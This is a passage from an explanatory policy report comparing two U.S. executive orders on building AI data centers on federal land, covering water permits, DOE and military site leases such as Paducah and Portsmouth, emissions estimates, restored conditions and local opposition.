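Other changes narrowed what a review must cover. Three weeks before EO 14318, the U.S. Army announced new NEPA procedures for water permits (*Army and Corps of Engineers publish implementing procedures*, 2025). In September 2025 the council issued nonbinding guidance that agencies need not study the effects of projects "separate in time, or separate in place", according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Federal Environmental Justice Tracker*. Under that guidance, an agency might review a data center without counting emissions from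 a distant gas plant built to supply it.

### Water permits

A nationwide permit authorizes a category of work that does minimal environmental harm. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *Army Corps of Engineers Asking for Recommendations to Improve Nationwide Permits* (2026) notes that a nationwide permit takes less time and money to obtain than an individual one. The Army Corps of Engineers published a new set of nationwide permits in January 2026, effective March 15. Nationwide Permit 39, for commercial and institutional developments, now names data centers, partly because industry asked for it, according to Sive, Paget & Riesel's *Army Corps Reissues and Modifies Nationwide Permits, Adding One New Permit* (2026).

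This fell well short of the AI Action Plan. The permit still limits the loss of protected waters to half an acre and requires advance notice to the Corps, according to Sidley's *U.S. Army Corps of Engineers Finalizes 2026 Nationwide Permit Reissuance and Modifications*. The only wholly new permit was for helping fish past barriers. The revision also began before EO 14318, as the Corps had proposed the new set of permits on June 18, 2025, according to the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *US Army Corps of Engineers announces finalization of nationwide permits*.

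Environmentalists still objected. NRDC's *Army Corps Reissues Fast‑Track Permits That Endanger Streams and Wetlands* called the change "a new shortcut for data centers". The Corps' announcement, *US Army Corps of Engineers announces publication of 2026 nationwide permits*, described the set as having "no major changes from 2021". The half-acre limit supports the Corps' description, at least for the largest projects. OpenAI needs permission to alter 72 acres of wetlands for a data center in Georgia, according to *OpenAI data center would fill 72 acres of wetlands* (Landers, 2026). That area is 144 times the limit. In April the Corps was also taking public comments on a Google proposal, according to Federal News Network's *Army Corps reviews Google data center proposal, seeks public input* (2026).

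The Corps may change these limits. In March 2026 it asked the public whether to revise them and the notice requirement, and whether to create new permit categories. Willson (2026) reported in *Energy, AI groups call for expanding streamlined water permits* that data center lobbyists urged the Corps to expand the program.

Lawsuits could have the opposite effect. In July several groups challenged the reissued permit for oil and gas pipelines, arguing that the Corps had failed to consult wildlife agencies, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Army Corps Sued Again For Failing to Protect Waterways, Endangered Wildlife* (2026). The Corps skipped that consultation for the whole set of permits, so the data center permit could be challenged on the same grounds. A new clause is meant to keep the other permits valid if a court strikes one down.

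A Supreme Court ruling has probably helped developers more than these permits have. In *Sackett v. EPA* (2023), the court removed many wetlands from the protection of the Clean Water Act, so developers can fill them without a federal permit. Dozens of data centers have skipped the permits as a result, according to *The 'time-consuming' permits dozens of data centers are skipping* (Willson, 2026). *Inside the federal push for a $6 billion data center* (Cline, 2026) describes an Arkansas project that moved faster because of the shift in wetlands policy.

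EPA and the Corps have since proposed even narrower definitions (Walton, *Federal Water Tap, September 8, 2026*, 2026). The proposal fits EO 14318's instruction to revise water rules, though it would apply to far more than data centers. Bisnow's *EPA Rule Change Speeds Up Wetland Projects* (2026) reported that the proposal could save developers months but would leave state rules in place, so the benefit would vary by state.

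### Terms kept, dropped and added

| Subject | EO 14141 | EO 14318 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal land for data centers | Yes | Yes | Kept |
| Categorical exclusions and FAST-41 | Mainly for federal sites | For any Qualifying Project | Kept and widened |
| Review of nationwide water permits | Yes | Yes | Kept |
| Programmatic review | NEPA studies | Endangered species consultation | Changed |
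| New clean power, matched hourly | Lease condition | None | Dropped |
| Developer pays for new transmission | Lease condition | None | Dropped |
| Labor, community and small-firm terms | Selection criteria and lease conditions | None | Dropped |
| Security standards and model evaluations | Lease conditions | None; the AI Action Plan recommends related measures | Dropped from the order |
| Financial support | Agencies consider existing loan programs | Loans, grants, tax incentives and purchase agreements | Widened |
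| NEPA presumption for aid below 50 percent | None | Yes | Added |
| EPA rule changes and reuse of contaminated sites | None | Yes | Added |

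## How federal land was offered after the revocation

Revoking EO 14141 took away no agency's power to lease land, because that power comes from acts of Congress. In section 9 of EO 14318, the White House cited the main ones:

- **DOE:** the Atomic Energy Act (42 U.S.C. 2201) and the law that created the department (42 U.S.C. 7256).
- **The military:** 10 U.S.C. 2667, which covers leases of land that the armed services are keeping but do not currently need.
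- **Interior:** the Federal Land Policy and Management Act (43 U.S.C. 1701 and following), the general law on public land run by the Bureau of Land Management.

Biden and Trump gave agencies very different directions on how to use these powers. Biden's EO 14141 set a minimum number of sites, to be met where possible, and a deadline for each main step. Section 9 of Trump's EO 14318 sets no minimum and no deadlines. DOE and Interior must "offer appropriate authorizations", but only for sites they identify themselves. The Secretary of Defense is to look for sites "as and when" he thinks it necessary or desirable.

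Trump's order also relaxed the rules for choosing developers. Biden's order called for competitive solicitations from the Departments of Defense and Energy, while section 9 of Trump's order requires competition only for military leases. The Departments of Energy and the Interior must consult industry about sites, and the Department of Commerce about which companies should get them.

### The Energy Department's sites

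On July 24, 2025, the day after the revocation, the Department of Energy (DOE) narrowed its 16 candidate sites to four: Idaho National Laboratory, the Oak Ridge Reservation in Tennessee, the Paducah plant in Kentucky and the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. DOE said the choice supported EO 14318 and two other Trump orders. EO 14318 probably had little to do with the selection, because it was one day old and DOE had drawn on responses to its April request for information. According to *DOE Announces Site Selection for AI Data Center and Energy Infrastructure Development*, the department hoped to choose private partners by the end of 2025 and was considering more sites.

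DOE invited applications for Idaho on September 8. By early October it had also sought proposals for Oak Ridge and Savannah River, according to Nuclear News' *DOE, NNSA open process to select energy suppliers for AI data centers* (2025). Idaho had about 44,000 acres available and Savannah River had 3,103, while Oak Ridge offered two plots of 95 and 150 acres. Winning applicants would build, run and eventually dismantle their projects, and arrange their own grid connections. *DOE Opportunity to Lease INL Land for AI Data Centers* (McDonald, Greenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that DOE offered long-term leases in Idaho and expected projects there to be viable without direct government funding. DOE asked for offers on Paducah in November.

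DOE announced its first developer on March 20, 2026, for a site outside the four sites. It and Commerce presented a plan for the former uranium enrichment plant at Portsmouth, Ohio. SB Energy, a subsidiary of the Japanese conglomerate SoftBank, would build a 10-gigawatt (GW) data center campus and 10 GW of new generation, including 9.2 GW from gas, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* (2026). Two cabinet secretaries held a groundbreaking ceremony that day.

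The ceremony came well before construction. In August, OpenAI agreed to lease about 8 GW of the campus from SB Energy for 20 years, with the first 800 megawatts (MW) due in 2028. Forster (2026), in *OpenAI announces plans to lease much of a proposed data center campus*, found it unclear whether OpenAI's first buildings would be on federal land. SB Energy had applied to fill streams and wetlands on a little over 1,000 acres of private land nearby, and hoped to start building there in October. According to the local reporter Salley (2026), in *Beyond the PORTS Fence*, the company was still filing permit applications in late October.

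Biden's EO 14141 imposed its conditions only through federal leases, so a company with private land next to a federal site could have avoided them by building on the private land first.

On July 20, 2026, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), DOE's nuclear weapons agency, chose the engineering contractor Amentum for an AI project at Savannah River. The plan pairs a 1 GW data center with about 2 GW of on-site generation, which would start with gas and move to nuclear power. NNSA (2026) gave no date for the switch and stressed that it had selected Amentum only to negotiate a phased lease. Amentum's consortium includes the data center company DC BLOX, according to World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026).

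Nine days later DOE announced developers for Paducah. DOE received proposals for Oak Ridge before its December 2025 deadline but turned them down for the time being, a spokesman told Pounds (*DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*). He said DOE would concentrate on completing and signing leases at Portsmouth and Paducah, and gave no other reason. He did not rule out data centers at Oak Ridge later. His remark is also the best evidence on the other two sites. It means that in late August 2026, months after the Portsmouth ceremony, DOE still had leases to finish there.

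Initial applications for Idaho were due on November 7, 2025. DOE is not known to have chosen a developer since.

### Military bases and Interior land

The Air Force made the first military offer on October 15, 2025, putting up 3,101 acres at five bases, two-thirds of it at Edwards Air Force Base in California. Breaking Defense's *Air Force offers federal land for private-sector AI data centers* reports that bidders had to pay at least fair market value, plus an estimated $250,000 for administrative costs, and to have completed three AI data centers of more than 100 MW each in the previous three years. The experience requirement ruled out newcomers, whereas Biden's order had offered technical help to small and medium-sized bidders. The Air Force expected to pick winners in January 2026, but no resulting lease is known.

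In April 2026 it offered another 4,700 acres at three bases in Alaska, with proposals due on June 29.

The Army followed in January 2026, offering 50-year leases at Fort Bliss and Fort Hood in Texas, Fort Bragg in North Carolina and Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. In March it conditionally selected the investment firm Carlyle for 1,384 acres at Fort Bliss and the data center operator CyrusOne for about 1,201 acres at Dugway. An Army spokesman later told CoStar (*Pentagon's real estate mission*) that negotiations were continuing. The Army projected that the data center at Fort Bliss would begin operating by fiscal 2027, which ends in September 2027, and the one at Dugway by 2029.

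The Air Force asked for cash rent in Alaska, while the Army prefers payment in kind, such as electricity, new infrastructure on the base or computing power. Payment in kind fits section 9, which requires military leases to support the Defense Department's "energy, workforce, and mission needs", but analysts told CoStar that it makes a project's income harder to predict and value.

In November 2026 the Army offered land at nine bases in nine states, this time for 25 years with a possible extension. Bids are due on January 18, 2027, according to *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects* (Cook, 2026). The list again includes Fort Hood and Fort Bragg, so the January offer had probably not produced a developer for either. The Army would consider a power plant alone, but not a data center alone. *Washington is offering prime military land to tech developers* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports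 that a developer must also be able to keep the base running for 14 days if the public grid fails.

The Interior Department has moved more slowly. By September 2026 the Bureau of Land Management had asked its state directors to list public land suitable for data centers, two people familiar with the request told The Salt Lake Tribune (*Trump orders BLM to find public land for data centers*, 2026). The directors sent their lists to the department's leaders, but no public offer of land or leases is known. EO 14141 had given the bureau the narrower job of finding land for clean power plants to supply data centers on DOE and military sites.

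The table gives the latest known status of each project with a selected developer, and of the two original DOE sites without one.

| Site | Developer | Signed federal lease | Construction and operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | None known | None known | Not started |
| Oak Ridge | None; DOE turned down proposals | None | Not started |
| Savannah River | Amentum, selected to negotiate | None known | Not started |
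| Paducah | Brookfield and NextEra | None known | Completion expected in 2031 or 2032 |
| Portsmouth | SB Energy | None known | Ceremony in March 2026; permit applications in October; first 800 MW due in 2028 |
| Fort Bliss | Carlyle, conditionally selected | None known | Operation projected by fiscal 2027 |
| Dugway | CyrusOne, conditionally selected | None known | Operation projected by 2029 |

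### Paducah under the two orders

Paducah is the clearest case for comparing the orders because DOE has published the size of both the campus and its power supply. The enrichment plant there closed in 2013, and DOE expects its cleanup to last until 2065 and cost about $17 billion, according to *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (Associated Press, carried by ABC News, 2026).

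The investment firm Brookfield would develop and run a 1.8 GW campus. The power company NextEra Energy would build 2 GW of gas-fired generation and up to 2.6 GW of batteries at or near the campus, and upgrade existing transmission lines. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) puts the total investment at more than $100 billion, all private, and gives 2031 as the expected end of construction. Tamborrino's *$100B data center campus coming to DOE land in Kentucky* (2026) reports that the full project would be finished in 2032 and that the campus would have 1.2 GW of computing capacity. The other 0.6 GW would presumably power cooling and other overhead.

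The plan comes close to meeting EO 14141's hourly clean-power requirement if only the quantity of power is considered. The gas plants could supply the full 1.8 GW day and night, but they would have to average 90 percent of their capacity. The batteries could cover short outages. DOE has not said how long they can run at full output, but if they match the 3.3 hours typical of batteries at new American solar projects, they could power the whole campus for almost five hours.

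The plan fails on the word "clean", since EO 14141 counted gas plants only with 90 percent carbon capture and DOE mentioned no capture at Paducah. The batteries don't solve this, since they only store electricity that another plant has generated. A rough calculation shows how much carbon dioxide is at stake, assuming that the campus runs at full load on gas alone and that the plants emit 0.4 metric tons per megawatt-hour, a typical figure for gas:

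- The campus uses 1,800 MW × 8,760 hours = about 15.8 million MWh a year.
- Generating that much power emits 15.8 million × 0.4 = about 6.3 million tons of carbon dioxide.
- To qualify as clean, the plants would have to capture and store about 5.7 million tons of it each year.

Capture equipment also consumes power, and the gas plants have only 0.2 GW more than the campus needs, so NextEra would probably have to build more generation too.

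EO 14141 did not ban gas plants on federal sites, so Brookfield could also have complied by keeping its gas plants and contracting separately for new clean plants whose output the grid could deliver to Paducah hour by hour. DOE announced no such contract. The Secretary of Energy could also have relaxed the requirement on public-interest grounds. Without such a contract or a relaxed requirement, Brookfield could not have signed the lease that Biden's order envisioned. The 2031 completion date would also have missed the order's target of full operation by the end of 2027.

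Paducah easily qualifies under EO 14318. Its load is 1.8 GW, well above the 100 MW threshold, and its cost is about $100 billion, well above the alternative threshold of $500 million. The order lists gas turbines as eligible equipment and does not limit the plants' emissions.

### Conditions that came back

Several of Biden's other conditions reappeared in the new projects, although EO 14141 no longer required them. The most prominent is that data centers should pay for their own power. In 2026 the White House promoted a Ratepayer Protection Pledge, in which technology companies committed to pay for the electricity their data centers need. In July it extended the pledge to several utilities, including three of the Paducah partners, and to most Republican governors. Tamborrino calls the pledge nonbinding.

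DOE and NNSA nevertheless cited it for Paducah and Savannah River. DOE said that generation and storage at Paducah would exceed the campus's needs, with the excess going to the regional grid. OpenAI said that SB Energy would pay the full cost of grid upgrades and new transmission lines for Portsmouth. Forster puts that cost at more than $4 billion.

These promises cover much of what Biden's lease terms would have required on cost, but a company could break one without breaching a lease. A regulator can still give such a promise legal force. Kentucky's Public Service Commission must approve the power agreement for Paducah, and it could reject one that shifted costs to other customers.

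In November 2026, the Army went beyond Biden's order by requiring bids to include power. *US Army Declares Plan to Build Private AI Data Centers* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes the Army's notice: "Proposals for a data center-only will not be considered." But the Army's purpose is to keep its bases running when the grid fails. It also wants net-zero water use for the projects at Fort Bliss and Dugway, according to 李's *以土地换算力*, a Chinese-language article that draws on Financial Times reporting.

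Some security terms returned too. In its January 2026 offer, the Army asked each bidder for a plan to manage cyber, physical and supply chain risks, according to DefenseScoop's *Army looks to lease out land on 4 military installations*. NNSA made any agreement at Savannah River subject to security evaluations. No agency is known to have brought back Biden's requirement that developers let the government evaluate the AI models they build on the site. That requirement was harder to revive in a lease with a company such as Brookfield or Carlyle, which would own a data center but not develop the models running in it.

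Since the revocation, labor terms have returned only as company promises. OpenAI said it and SB Energy would "work to prioritize local workers" at Portsmouth, and that it would cooperate with unions on training. It did not promise prevailing wages or a project labor agreement, which Biden's order had favored but not required.

Agencies and companies have said more about consulting communities. DOE promised to consult states, local governments and tribes when it chose its four sites. In January, the Army told bidders to describe how they would assess local sentiment and the risk of opposition. In Ohio, OpenAI and SB Energy each pledged $40 million for community projects, and OpenAI promised annual reports on hiring, water and energy use.

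A few terms did not depend on an executive order. For example, federal law required the Air Force and the Army to obtain fair market value for their land, so that condition survived the revocation.

### Local objections

Opposition to data centers grew while agencies were offering this land. A University of Pennsylvania poll in August 2026 found that about three in five American adults opposed new ones in their area, a sharp rise in four months, according to Cook. Shortly before the Army's November offer, the group Veterans for Public Lands called for a pause on building data centers on public land.

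This opposition may be one reason the government favors the land program. SEJ's *Trump Admin Is Repurposing Federal Land for A.I. Data Centers* (2026) quotes a July 2026 news report that officials were using federal land partly to overcome local resistance. Both counties around Oak Ridge adopted two-year moratoriums on data centers, though Pounds notes that these do not apply in the city itself. DOE did not cite the moratoriums when it turned down the Oak Ridge proposals.

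Many objections concern water and electricity bills. At Portsmouth, OpenAI promised a closed cooling system that recirculates its water. The company said that once the system is filled, the campus would use about as much water as an office building with a similar number of people. It will publish an estimate only when the design is final. DOE says projects that can generate more power than they need will lower prices for everyone else. That depends on how much power the campus uses. At Paducah, the gas plants can supply only 0.2 GW more than the campus's full load, and the batteries store power but don't generate it.

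In response to environmental concerns, the Army cut the land available at Fort Bliss to 1,384 acres for "cultural and environmental considerations", according to DefenseScoop, and said that its leasing process follows environmental law. Jason Walter, an economist at the University of Tulsa, warned that a data center at Fort Hood would probably affect water supplies in nearby Copperas Cove.

Walter also said that a data center on federal land might be exempt from local taxes while still needing local roads and services, and that payment in kind could make this worse. Energy Secretary Chris Wright, however, has promised that DOE's sites will bring communities more tax revenue and thousands of jobs. For Paducah, DOE expects about 8,000 construction jobs but only 600 permanent ones.
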